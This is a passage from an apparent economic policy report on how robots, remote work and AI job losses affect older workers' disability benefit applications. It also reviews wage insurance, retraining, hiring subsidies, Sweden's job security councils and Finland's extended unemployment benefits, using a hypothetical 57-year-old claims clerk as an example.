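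Critics of SSDI see numbers like these as evidence that people use it as long-term unemployment pay. If they did, applications should have jumped when unemployment benefits ran out, but *Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance in the Great Recession* (2016), by Mueller, Rothstein and von Wachter, found no sign of a jump. The high refusal rate does suggest that many applicants could still have done some kind of work. But the agency found that about 400,000 applicants who would probably not have applied without the recession met its definition of disability. Many of them must have been working, or hoping to work, with a condition that already limited them severely.

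The evidence only partly applies to the clerk. Miners, factory workers and high school dropouts mostly did physical work, and once an injury or illness kept them from doing it, they could pass step four of the disability process. The recession also affected office workers, but the 33% who qualified because of their limitations and lack of transferable skills probably included few people with a background like hers.

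### Why applications fell after 2010

SSDI applications from workers have fallen since the recession, from about 2.9 million in 2010 to about 1.8 million in 2022, according to the Social Security Administration. Awards fell over the same period from just over a million to a little over half a million. Some of the later drop came during the pandemic, when the agency closed its field offices and applying became harder.

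Deshpande and colleagues (2026) used individual workers' records to find out why the numbers fell. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results. The main cause was a drop in applications, followed by lower award rates among less-skilled men. Changes in eligibility did not explain the decline. Employment among less-skilled men was rising, and Deshpande and colleagues attribute the drop in applications to better job opportunities.

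When work became easier to find, fewer people with health problems applied for disability benefits, the reverse of what happened in the coal bust. Today's low number of applications is therefore weak evidence of how healthy older workers are, and it could rise again if their job prospects worsened. It is unclear why job opportunities improved, but Altindag and colleagues think robots may be part of the reason.

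### Fewer applications where robots arrived

Altindag and colleagues obtained confidential counts of SSDI applications for 557 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. They compared the change in each zone's application rate between 2004 and 2016 with its increase in industrial robots. Because a booming local economy could attract robots and also discourage applications, they predicted each zone's robot adoption from its mix of industries in 1970 and how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe between 1994 and 2004.

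The table shows the effect of one additional robot per 1,000 workers. The middle column shows the drop within each group. The last column shows each group's share of the total drop, which also depends on the group's size.

| Group | Change in yearly applications per 100,000 people in the group | Share of the total decline |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 18 to 64 | −8.2 | 100% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | −6.0 | 24% |
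| Aged 35 to 54 | −6.1 | 44% |
| Aged 55 to 64 | −13.4 | 30% |
| Men aged 55 to 64 | −9.4* | 17% |
| Women aged 55 to 64 | −16.7 | 15% |

(An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance. Shares do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Older workers responded most, although people aged 35 to 54 account for more of the total because there are more of them. The average zone gained 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies about 35,000 fewer disability applications a year across the 557 zones. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the application rate by about 0.75% in relative terms, so the average zone's increase lowered it by less than 2%. National applications fell by about a fifth between 2010 and 2016, so robots can explain only a small part of the decline.

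One likely reason for the effect is that robots took over work that wears people out. In car factories they handle heavy parts, weld and work near toxic substances, and in warehouses they lift and carry, according to Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution*. Gihleb and colleagues (2022) found that robots reduced work injuries in the United States and Germany. But Umblijs and Østbakken (2025) linked robots in Norwegian factories to more sick leave, partly for back and joint problems among workers doing routine manual jobs.

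Another likely reason is that older people kept their jobs. The share of 55- to 64-year-olds in work rose by about 0.28 percentage points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers in a zone. Altindag and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, which may be connected, since someone whose back hurts less can work for longer.

The result rests heavily on one industry. Car manufacturing accounted for 81% of new US industrial robots between 2004 and 2016, so the study mostly compares areas that make cars with areas that don't. Carmakers were also recovering from the crisis of 2008 and 2009, which could have reduced applications even without robots. When Altindag and colleagues controlled for changes in local car employment, the estimate hardly changed. They also found no difference in application trends before 2004 between areas with many car jobs and areas with few. These checks support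 the result for car-making areas, but they don't show that it holds for automation in general.

### People who lost jobs to robots

In *Robots and Non-Participation*, Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026) estimate that each additional robot pushed four US workers out of the labor force between 1993 and 2014. Younger people tended to get more education, while older workers left for good, often through early retirement or disability benefits. According to Vu and Yin's summary, middle-aged workers turned to disability benefits and older workers mostly retired early, with early retirement accounting for about 39% of the total. In an earlier draft of the research, disability benefits accounted for about 10% of the exits, and all of the increase came from men.

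The same draft examined whether people were claiming benefits without being ill. Among white Americans without jobs, those in areas with more robots reported worse health and were more likely to have gone without seeing a doctor because of the cost. Their health may have deteriorated after they lost their jobs and their insurance. If so, their later disability claims would be both genuine and a result of the layoff. The draft could not rule out that some people with milder conditions also used SSDI as a substitute for a job.

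Vu and Yin studied people who already had disabilities and found that robots reduced employment most for the youngest workers (16 to 24) and the oldest (55 to 64). People without college degrees also did worse. Those who kept their jobs lost little pay, so the main harm was not working at all. Vu and Yin estimate that robots displaced about 213,000 workers with disabilities, and that this now costs SSDI and Medicare about $620 million a year. That is about $2,900 a year for each displaced worker, so they must be assuming that most of these people did not go onto benefits. The cost estimate is a rough calculation from employment losses, and they did not observe who applied for benefits.

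These findings seem to contradict those of Altindag and colleagues, but the studies cover different years. In *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (2023), Chung and Lee found that robots at first replaced local workers, then began to increase local employment between 2005 and 2016, mainly because of the car industry. Altindag and colleagues likewise found that employment in areas with more robots fell in the early years and rose after about 2010. Disability applications there showed no decline in periods ending in 2013 and a clear decline in every period ending in 2015 or later. Di Giacomo and Lerch's data stop in 2014, so they mostly cover the years when robots were still reducing employment.

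The studies also measure different things. Di Giacomo and Lerch examine what happened to people who left the labor force, while Altindag and colleagues count every application in an area, including those from people whose jobs were never at risk. Both sets of findings can be true of the same town. Suppose, for illustration, that robots put 30 people out of work and three of them apply for SSDI, while 11 others who would have applied keep working because a machine now does the lifting. Applications fall by eight, although the three displaced applicants are worse off.

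Vu and Yin studied a different group, people who already have disabilities. These people may lose a job without making a new application for disability benefits, because they have applied before or already receive them. Those with limited sight or hearing, who lost the most employment, may also gain nothing when robots take over lifting.

Together, the studies suggest that automation raises applications for disability benefits when it leaves people with health problems without a job they can do, and lowers them when it makes their existing jobs easier. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks the machine takes over and on whether the employer still needs the worker. The evidence is better for factories than for offices.

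### The jobs that remote work opened

Remote work offers a test of what happens when more seated jobs become available. Bloom and colleagues compared employment in 86 groups of occupations before the pandemic (2018 and 2019) and after it (July 2022 to June 2024). The number of employed people with physical disabilities rose from about 3.2 million to 3.6 million, while employment among people without disabilities barely changed.

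The gains were larger in occupations where more people had started working from home. To avoid counting remote work that disabled workers had asked for themselves, Bloom and colleagues measured it among workers without disabilities. Each percentage point increase in remote work raised full-time employment of people with physical disabilities by about 1%. Remote work rose by 36 percentage points in computer jobs and by four in teaching. It explains between 68% and 85% of the rise in full-time employment. Its effect on total employment, which includes part-time jobs, was smaller and less certain.

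Pay for workers with disabilities fell by 1.4% in occupations with a lot of remote work and rose by 2.5% in the others. If the increase in employment had come from employers becoming more eager to hire these workers, their pay in the remote-work occupations should have risen. The drop fits the idea that more people with disabilities became able or willing to do these jobs once they could avoid the commute and control their surroundings. The growth also came from people who had not been looking for work, the group most likely to be considering benefits.

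Remote work may also help people keep a job after their health worsens. Bloom and colleagues looked at people who were employed without a disability and reported one a year later. Those studied after the pandemic were 11% more likely to still be working than those studied before it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of remote work, but it covers the point at which many people would otherwise apply for SSDI.

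Results for older workers are similar. *Has Remote Work Improved Employment Outcomes for Older People with Disabilities?* (Liu and Quinby, 2024) uses the Health and Retirement Study to follow Americans aged 51 to 64 who had a work-limiting condition and did not consider themselves fully retired. Their employment rate rose from 47% in 2018 to 52% in 2022. Nearly all of the growth was in occupations that can be done remotely, whose share rose from 23.2% to 28.6%. After adjusting for health and the strong job market, Liu and Quinby estimate that remote work raised the group's employment by about 10%. Older people without disabilities had no significant gain.

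Remote work also drew in significant numbers of older people with disabilities who had recently worked, but never in jobs that could be done remotely. Among people out of work for at least four years, employment rose 18% for those who had previously held such jobs and did not rise for those who hadn't. People already in these jobs gained less, perhaps because their employers had made adjustments before the pandemic.

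The sample is small, with fewer than 500 people with disabilities in each of the two years. It also covers an unusual period, when employers were short of staff and Social Security offices had been closed. Some people who would otherwise have applied for benefits may have looked for work instead. Liu and Quinby suggest that remote work could reduce SSDI applications, but neither they nor Bloom and colleagues measured that effect.

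### What AI could change

AI could reverse some of these gains. Jobs done mostly on a computer can be done remotely, but they are also the jobs in which AI can do the most. Computer occupations had the largest increase in remote work that Bloom and colleagues mention, and Sanzenbacher estimates that older programmers have become more likely to stop working since ChatGPT's release.

Robots took over heavy tasks, often leaving a job that was easier for an older worker, whereas AI takes over seated work, leaving fewer jobs that someone with bad knees or a weak heart can do. In the earlier formula, both that person's chance of finding a suitable job and the job's pay fall. By this reasoning, AI should increase SSDI applications among older people with physical limits, with a larger increase among those who cannot stand for long.

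This is an inference from studies of other technologies, but a rough calculation suggests the possible size of the effect. Bloom and colleagues' lower estimate implies that remote work brought about 230,000 people with physical disabilities into full-time jobs. If AI eliminated half of those jobs and a quarter of the people who lost them applied for SSDI, that would add about 29,000 applications, spread over however long AI took to eliminate the jobs. According to Altindag and colleagues, robots prevented slightly more applications than that each year. Both fractions are guesses, and the total leaves out everyone who already had a seated job before the pandemic.

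The loss of seated jobs would also affect people who have never worked in an office. Liu and Quinby found older people with disabilities moving from jobs that were not suited to remote work into jobs that were. In 2022, a home care aide who hurt her back at 56 might have become a remote customer service agent. If AI handles the calls, an aide with the same injury is more likely to apply for disability benefits. She would have a better chance of getting them than a former claims clerk because she can no longer do her past work.

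The effect on disability claims may not be large. Altindag and colleagues repeated their analysis using each area's share of routine jobs, which include much clerical work as well as factory work. Applications fell more in areas with more routine jobs, and again the drop was largest among older workers. Those areas had been losing routine office jobs to computers, so automating offices does not necessarily lead to more disability claims. But the measure can't separate clerks from machine operators, and the study covers years when work was becoming easier to find, whereas a clerk laid off in late 2026 faces a much weaker job market.

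AI may also help some people with disabilities keep working, for example by transcribing meetings for deaf employees or describing charts to blind ones. But these tools may well benefit professionals rather than the clerical workers who lose their jobs. The payroll data also show no mass displacement of older workers so far, and without displacement there is little reason for disability applications to rise.

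### More applications than awards

If AI leads older desk workers to apply for disability benefits, awards will probably rise much less than applications. Many would fail at step four, as the clerk probably would, because they can still do their old desk work. A miner or machine operator who applied after a layoff often could no longer do his old job, so past waves of job loss are a better guide to how many office workers will apply for benefits than to how many will receive them.

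Using figures from the Great Recession, Altindag and colleagues estimated that each extra application had an expected cost of about $97,600 in SSDI and Medicare benefits. At that rate, 29,000 applications would cost $2.8 billion over the years that people stayed on benefits. The estimate assumes that 41.8% of applicants succeed. If only half as many did, benefits would cost about half as much, but much of the burden would then fall on rejected applicants, who would spend their savings while they waited for a decision.

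Some desk workers would qualify for disability benefits, but often only after their health had worsened or their desk job had dropped out of the five-year record. Awards could therefore rise years after layoffs do. Some of the others would stop looking for work and live on a spouse's income or savings until they could claim a retirement pension at 62. In Di Giacomo and Lerch's data, early retirement was far more common than going onto disability benefits.

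### Looking for the effect in the data

National statistics are unlikely to show the effect of these job losses on disability applications soon. The Social Security Administration publishes the number of applications each month, and awards by age, sex and diagnosis, but it does not appear to publish applications by former occupation. By the rough estimate given earlier, about 100,000 people aged 55 and over lost long-held office jobs between 2023 and 2025. If one in ten applied, that would be about 3,300 applications a year out of roughly two million, which is much smaller than the ordinary month-to-month changes.

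The agency could use its own files to test whether AI is having the effect suggested here. Applicants must describe their past jobs, and the agency has records of which employer paid them and when. It could compare people who left insurance companies and call centers after 2022 with people of the same age who left similar jobs before then, counting applications and awards separately. If AI is having this effect, applications from former office workers should rise first, and a growing share of them should be refused at step four.

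## Wage insurance, retraining and hiring subsidies

Wage insurance has some of the strongest evidence of any US policy for getting displaced workers over 50 back into jobs. It paid people who took a lower-paid job up to half the difference in wages for two years. In a large study, eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more, and the government gained more than it spent. But the program stopped taking new workers in 2022, and it never covered jobs lost to AI. Retraining can also help, though usually less for older people, while subsidies to employers in Germany and Finland did little to raise employment. Nearly all of this research measures employment and pay, and very little examines whether workers could physically cope with the job.

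### Who qualified and how much they received

Wage insurance was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the program for trade-displaced workers that Congress created in 1962. The workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then decided whether the firm had lost sales to imports, moved production abroad, or lost business because a customer or supplier had done so. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at that plant during a set period. Most of the money went to training and to extended unemployment benefits for trainees.

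Congress added wage insurance as a pilot in 2002 and made it permanent in 2009. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive 2024) reports that workers had to be at least 50 when they started a new job with a different employer, and that the job had to pay less than the old one and no more than $50,000 a year. The program paid up to half the difference in wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. From 2009 to 2011, the pay limit was $55,000 and the maximum benefit was $12,000. The two years began when the worker found a job or when regular unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first, so a search that outlasted those benefits used up some of the time.

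If $w_0$ is yearly pay in the old job and $w$ is yearly pay in the new one, a worker's income before she reached the limit was

$$w + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_0 - w)$$

If the program had covered the claims clerk when she went from $48,450 a year to $34,900 in full-time home care, she would have received half the $13,550 difference, which is $6,775 a year or about $565 a month. Two full years of payments would total $13,550, but she would reach the $10,000 limit in the eighteenth month. The payments would replace about 37% of the pay she lost in those two years, and about a fifteenth of what the move would cost her by age 67.

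The formula pays more when the new job pays less. If she found a customer service job at $42,830 instead, she would receive only $2,810 a year. Customer service pays $7,930 a year more than home care, but wage insurance halves that gap, so she has less reason to hold out for the seated job. This shortens the job search, as the policy intends, but it also gives someone with arthritis more reason to take a job that could harm her.

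People who could work only a few hours a day got even less help, because part-time workers qualified only if they worked at least 20 hours a week and were also in approved training. The clerk would receive nothing if she did one three-hour visit each weekday, since that adds up to only 15 hours a week.

### Workers just under and just over 50

Hyman and colleagues measured the effect of wage insurance using its age limit, the same approach as in the studies of disability age cutoffs. They linked TAA petitions to government earnings records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. A sudden jump in employment at age 50 is probably due to the program.

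The vocational grid used in disability decisions also becomes more generous at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove this effect, Hyman and colleagues examined workers whose petitions the Department of Labor had rejected, who could not get wage insurance but were subject to the same disability rules. Two years after the layoff, the employment rate among workers with approved petitions was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it. Among those with rejected petitions, it was 7.7 points lower. The difference, about 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance on employment two years after the layoff.

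The table shows the results over four years. Earnings are in 2010 dollars and leave out the wage insurance payments themselves.

| Outcome | Workers just under 50 | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Time until first new job | 5.9 quarters | 1 quarter shorter |
| Total time out of work | 7.2 quarters | 1.3 quarters shorter |
| Total earnings | $68,630 | $18,260 higher |
| Found any new job | 80% | No clear change |
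| Pay in first full quarter of new job | $7,929 | No clear change |
| Changed industry within three years | 63% | No clear change |

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero by the end of the fourth. About two thirds of the extra earnings came from more people working and the rest from higher pay among those who worked.

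Pay did not fall, which is surprising because a subsidy for low wages should encourage people to accept lower offers. Hyman and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. Eligible workers probably accepted lower offers, but they also returned to work sooner, before a long gap in employment could reduce what employers offered. Supporters of wage insurance had also hoped it would help people move from declining industries into growing ones, but there was no sign of that.

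The program more than paid for itself. Payments and administration cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including those who never claimed. The government recovered about $10,800 per eligible worker, slightly more than half from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from extra tax. The benefit savings would probably be smaller outside TAA, since most people's unemployment benefits end after six months even if they haven't found work. But the extra tax alone would still have covered the cost.

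Nearly half of the estimated employment effect at two years comes from the drop among workers with rejected petitions, which is large for a change in disability rules to have caused. If something else caused part of it, the true effect is smaller. However, the program still saved money when Hyman and colleagues left out the rejected petitions. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for the program. If it instead covered every displaced worker over 50, some recipients would take jobs that other people would have filled, and employers might lower their wage offers.

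The results also come from people who lost jobs at about 50, so they may not apply to the clerk, who is 57. The disability rules loosen again at 55, and employment dropped sharply at that age among workers who could claim wage insurance. Some people in their late fifties evidently prefer or need disability benefits even when they could get a subsidy for working.

Wage insurance also does nothing for people who never find a job. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) reports that 18% of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had collected unemployment benefits or done some paid work after the layoff, then left the labor force. Offering wage insurance earlier might have kept some of them looking for work, but probably not those whose health ruled out the available jobs.

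The earnings records don't include occupation or health, so it is unknown whether recipients could physically do their new jobs. The first new job lasted about one quarter longer for eligible workers, mainly because it started sooner, so there is no sign that subsidized jobs ended early because workers couldn't keep up. But trade mostly displaces factory workers, so many recipients were probably used to physical work. A former claims clerk who quit a home care job because her knees failed would lose the subsidy, and Social Security could still deny her disability benefits because of her old desk job.

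### Why Canada's and Germany's schemes did less

Two other countries have tested wage insurance, with weaker results. The table compares the schemes as Hyman and colleagues describe them.

| Scheme | Share of lost pay covered | Duration | Condition that limited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 to 2022 | 50% | Up to two years | Job loss due to trade |
| Canada, 1990s | 75% | Two years | Full-time job within 26 weeks |
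| Germany, workers of 50 and over | 50%, then 30% | Two years | Application before starting the job |

Canada's Earnings Supplement Project was a randomized trial in five cities, open to displaced workers of all ages. It was more generous than the US program, but its effects were modest and few people used it. In a follow-up survey, its evaluators found that the main barrier was "an inability to find suitable new full-time work in time."

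The US pilot also required workers to find a new job within 26 weeks, and few claimed the benefit. Congress dropped the deadline in 2009. More than 30% of eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the deadline would have excluded them. Older people usually search for longer, so a short deadline is especially unsuitable for a program aimed at them.

Germany's scheme required workers to apply before starting the new job, and many did not know it existed. Researchers sent information about it to randomly selected older jobseekers. This made more of them aware of the scheme but only slightly increased its use, and too few people used the scheme to give a clear estimate of its effect on employment. Other German studies found that job centers paid little attention to programs for older workers and that approval was harder to get for jobs outside collective pay agreements.

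Both schemes failed mainly because few people could use them, so neither is strong evidence against wage insurance itself. But the Canadian rule shows how an incentive to work can exclude people with physical limits. A displaced worker who could stand for only half a day could not get a payment, even if she found part-time work quickly.

### What happened after 2022

A 2015 law set TAA to end unless Congress renewed it, and Congress did not. The program began shutting down on July 1, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). People already in it could keep their benefits, but the U.S. Department of Labor could no longer approve new petitions, so newly displaced workers could not get its wage insurance either.

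The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) reports that the department kept receiving petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) after the program's termination but had no power to investigate them. By March 3, 2025, there were 1,147 petitions covering an estimated 192,296 workers, including 451 at the insurer State Farm and 500 at Lincoln National Life Insurance.

Eligibility for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) depended on why a worker was laid off. While the program was running, a claims clerk might have qualified for wage insurance if her insurer had moved her job abroad, but not if it had given the work to an AI system.

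### Retraining at 57

The national evaluation of TAA, which ran from 2004 to 2011, compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. In the fourth year after the layoff, participants were earning about $3,300 less, according to D'Amico and Schochet's summary, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012). The summary estimates the program's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. The evaluation also tried to measure the effects of the wage insurance pilot for older workers, but the evaluators had "serious doubts about the quality of the comparison group matches."

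Workers who enroll in long training programs may have worse job prospects than those who don't, and it is hard to correct for this by matching on age, schooling and past pay. Hyman avoided the problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) by comparing about 300,000 workers whose approval depended partly on how lenient their investigator was, much as Maestas and colleagues did with disability examiners. Approval for TAA raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Each dollar of net public cost produced about $2.70 of benefit for workers. Hyman's method is more convincing than matching, and his ten-year follow-up captures gains that a four-year study would miss because people are still training or have only just finished.

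A gain that lasts ten years would suit a 57-year-old, who may retire when it ends. But she also has less time to recover the cost of training. A year of full-time study would cost the clerk $34,900 in home care pay. If she then worked until 67, she would need a job paying about $3,900 a year more than home care just to break even. A 30-year-old who gave up the same amount and worked until 67 would need less than $1,000 a year more. (These figures ignore tuition and any unemployment benefits.)

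*The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) estimated that a year of college raised the long-term earnings of displaced workers aged 35 and over in Washington State by about 8% for men and 10% for women. For the clerk, 10% of home care pay is $3,490 a year, or about $31,400 over nine years, slightly less than the pay she would give up to study. Shorter courses would probably make more financial sense at her age.

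Hyman and colleagues note that a review of more than 200 studies of employment programs also found weaker results for older participants. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examines participants in the government's main job training system. About 65% of people in their early twenties retrained successfully, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 54 and 50% by age 60. The gap came mainly from pay, since younger people's wages grow quickly as they gain experience, whereas older people have to match the higher wages they used to earn. Still, about half of people in their late fifties counted as successes.

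### Training people out of AI-exposed jobs

The most relevant study for the clerk's occupation is *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which covers trainees from jobs that AI can do. It used records of 1.9 million periods of government-funded training from 2012 to 2024 and compared trainees with similar people who had received only help with finding a job. Before 2020, training raised the pay of workers from highly exposed occupations by about $900 a quarter. In 2022 to 2024, the gain was $2,900 a quarter. Workers from less exposed occupations had large gains throughout.

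The first version of the study attributed the gains partly to employers' unusual shortage of staff in 2022 and 2023. It also found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. A clerk who retrains in the weaker job market of late 2026 should expect less than $11,600.

The rise in gains came mainly from moves to occupations less exposed to AI, many of which are physical. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the trainees with the most exposed jobs were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, while those with the least exposed jobs tended to be movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers. The clerk is unlikely to train as a mover, but advice to look for work that AI can't do could easily lead her to a nursing assistant course, which might raise her pay but leave her in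 a job she can't do for long.

Some seated jobs, such as driving a school bus, have low exposure to AI. Before enrolling someone with bad knees in a course, training advisers could check government figures on how much standing, kneeling and lifting the resulting job requires, though nothing in these studies indicates that they do. Training for another desk job avoids these physical demands, but the new job may also be exposed to AI, and recent training for skilled seated work can count against a later disability claim.

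### Paying employers to hire older workers

Hiring subsidies address employers' reluctance to hire older workers. Germany has offered to pay part of the wage when a firm hires an unemployed person aged 50 or over. In *Do Hiring Subsidies Reduce Unemployment Among Older Workers?* (2012), Boockmann, Zwick and colleagues studied two changes in eligibility, one that widened the group who qualified and one that narrowed it. The subsidy raised employment consistently only among women in the former East Germany. For other groups, firms mostly collected the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway.

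In 2006 Finland cut payroll costs for employers of low-paid, full-time workers over 54. Huttunen, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2013), in *The Employment Effects of Low-Wage Subsidies*, found no effect on the employment rate. Some part-time workers moved to full-time jobs, probably because only full-time workers qualified. A full-time requirement may help a healthy person who wants more hours, but it is the wrong incentive for someone who could keep working for years on short shifts.

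Singapore has paid employers part of the wages of lower-paid older citizens since 2011. In 2025 its Senior Employment Credit covered up to 7% of pay for workers aged 60 and over earning up to S$4,000 a month. The credit applies to existing staff as well as new hires, so it supports people who want to stay in their jobs, but it also pays employers for many workers they would have kept anyway.

Singapore has done more than Germany or Finland to adapt jobs to older workers. It has given employers grants to redesign jobs, for instance by buying equipment that makes lifting easier, and to offer part-time work to people who reach retirement age. It is hard to know how many careers these grants lengthened without comparing the firms that received them with similar firms that did not. Still, unlike a wage subsidy, which only lowers the cost of employing an older person, a grant for a hoist or a shorter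 shift can make her able to do the job.

### Sweden's job security councils

In Sweden, employers and unions jointly run job security councils, which help workers who are being laid off. Employers fund the councils with a small percentage of payroll under collective agreements. TRR, the council for salaried staff in private companies, dates from 1974 and was designed for workers such as clerks. Its advisers can start helping people during the notice period, and the help may include career counseling, contacts with employers and short courses. Older staff with long service can also receive payments on top of unemployment benefits.

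The OECD reported in *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015) that about 85% of displaced Swedish workers found a job within a year, a high rate by international standards. Older and less educated workers did less well. It is unclear how much the councils contributed, since Sweden also has long-established public employment services and the white-collar workers TRR serves are relatively easy to place.

Since 2022 Sweden has also paid people in mid-career to study. Those who have worked for at least eight years can receive 80% of their pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks. They can apply until the year they turn 62. This replaces much of the lost pay that makes a year of study a poor investment for the clerk.

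An adviser who meets the clerk in person can learn that she can stand for only two hours and look for a job that allows for it. Wage insurance and hiring subsidies don't provide this kind of advice. But the councils are judged mainly by how many clients find work, so a client who takes a shop job counts as a success even if the job hurts her knees.

### Laws against age discrimination

Age-discrimination law could in theory help or hurt older applicants. The law makes it riskier to reject someone for being 57, but also riskier to dismiss her later, so a cautious employer might avoid hiring her. Dismissed workers also have a much clearer case to take to court than rejected applicants.

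*State Age Protection Laws and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act* (Lahey, 2008) provides some support for the pessimistic view. After federal enforcement became stronger in 1979, white men over 50 in states with their own age-discrimination laws worked 1 to 1.5 fewer weeks a year than those in other states and were slightly less likely to find a new job.

More recent work on age-discrimination laws is more favorable, at least in normal times. Neumark and Song (2013) found that when the United States raised the full retirement age for Social Security, more older people kept working in states with stronger laws. The laws seem to have helped people who already wanted to stay in work. But Neumark and Button's *Did Age Discrimination Protections Help Older Workers Weather the Great Recession?* (2014) found very little evidence that stronger state laws protected older workers in that downturn,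 and some signs that they made things worse. One explanation is that discrimination is harder to detect when a firm is rejecting almost everyone. Another is that employers unsure about future business are especially wary of hiring people who would be costly to dismiss.

Mass layoffs caused by AI could create similar conditions. Age discrimination law also does not help the clerk if she cannot do the physical work, because rejecting her for failing to meet a genuine lifting requirement is not age discrimination. Even perfect enforcement would only give her the same chance as a 30-year-old with the same physical limitations.

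### Proposals made in 2026

Concern about AI layoffs led to many proposals in 2026. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls them "a soup, not a plan." Two bills in Congress come closest to helping someone like the clerk.

The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Linda Sánchez introduced in March, would reopen TAA. It would raise the earnings limit for wage insurance from $50,000 to $70,000 and the maximum payment from $10,000 to $20,000, and both would then rise with prices. Under these limits, the clerk would receive the full $13,550 for her two years in home care, but she would still have to show that she lost her clerk's job because of trade.

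The second bill addresses AI more directly. Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23, as Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and support retraining for people affected by AI. Benefits could last 52 weeks, but only if the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. If AI eliminated office jobs while the rest of the economy did well, the clerk might never get the extra weeks.

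Neither bill has become law. Each will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Outside Congress, the center-left research group Third Way wants a federal wage insurance program for people whom AI pushes into lower-paid jobs. The AI company Anthropic includes wage insurance and training grants in its policy proposals for a moderate rise in unemployment, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. The economist Robert Litan, who was already proposing wage insurance in the 1980s, published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* in October 2026. The same month, the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez's *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026) proposed letting unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would bring the United States a little closer to Sweden's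 system.

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, launched a $500 million private fund called Raise Us in 2026 to help workers through the AI transition, with Bank of America and Anthropic among its first partners, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. If the whole fund were divided evenly among the 6.1 million workers who are both highly exposed to AI and least able to adapt, each would get about $80.

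Critics such as Solon and Gramm doubt that any of these programs will work. In an article published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, they argue that earlier programs did little for the workers they were meant to help and were costly for everyone else. The national evaluation of TAA supports them on training, but Hyman's later study and the results for wage insurance do not. Their worry that aid keeps people idle also does not apply to wage insurance, because it pays only people who have jobs.

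Deciding who lost a job to AI is a harder problem. TAA investigators had trouble separating the effects of trade from those of technology, and a layoff blamed on AI may really be an ordinary cost cut. Covering every displaced worker over 50, whatever the cause, would avoid this problem. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, roughly 185,000 people aged 55 and over return to work each year after losing a long-held job. If half of them earned less than before and received the average past payment of $5,600, the program would cost about $520 million a year before any savings. Covering people aged 50 to 54 and those who had held their jobs for less time would add to that cost.

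Congress could also change wage insurance to cover the part-time hours that people with physical limits can work. The House bill leaves the part-time rules unchanged, so the clerk would still get nothing for one home care visit each weekday. If the program covered those hours, it would pay her $17,675 a year, half the gap between her old salary and the $13,100 she would earn. Her payments would reach even the new $20,000 limit in the fourteenth month, when she would be about 59 and three years from her Social Security pension.

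## Early retirement and easier disability rules for older workers

Wage insurance and hiring subsidies help only people who end up in a job. Several European countries have also let displaced older workers stop working, either by paying them benefits until their pensions began or by loosening disability rules with age. Many people who could have kept working left the workforce through these schemes, especially in occupations that technology was changing. When governments tightened them, some people worked longer and others moved to a different benefit. Most of the schemes still open in 2026 require a long career, often in strenuous work, so a claims clerk who moves into home care at 57 would rarely qualify. In the United States, her main option for retiring early is to claim Social Security at 62, which permanently reduces her pension.

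### Finland's unemployment tunnel

Finnish jobseekers can usually draw earnings-related unemployment benefits for 300 to 500 weekdays. People who had reached a certain age when those days ran out could keep drawing benefits until they took a pension. Finns called this the "unemployment tunnel". When the age limit was 61, someone who lost a job at 59 could collect ordinary benefits for 500 weekdays, just under two years, and then go straight onto the extended benefits. Job centers did little to make these people look for work.

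In Finland, the risk of becoming unemployed jumped about two years before the age limit for extended unemployment benefits, and the age at which it jumped shifted whenever the government moved the limit. According to *Shortening the period of extended unemployment benefits increases employment among older workers* (2020), a press release from the Finnish economic research institute VATT, the scheme encouraged companies to aim dismissals at people who could use it.

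Yashiro, Kyyrä and colleagues (2022), in *Technology, labour market institutions and early retirement*, asked whether the tunnel mattered more for people whose work technology was changing. They used records of private-sector employees aged 50 to 64 between 2007 and 2017, and rated each occupation on its risk of automation, how routine its tasks were and how much computer skill it needed. During those years the age for entering the tunnel rose from 57 to 58 and then to 59. People of 57 and 58 therefore had access in some years and not in others, which makes it possible to separate the tunnel's effect from that of age. In simplified form, the model is

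$$\Pr(\text{leaves work}) = \alpha + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 U + \beta_3 (T \times U) + \delta X$$

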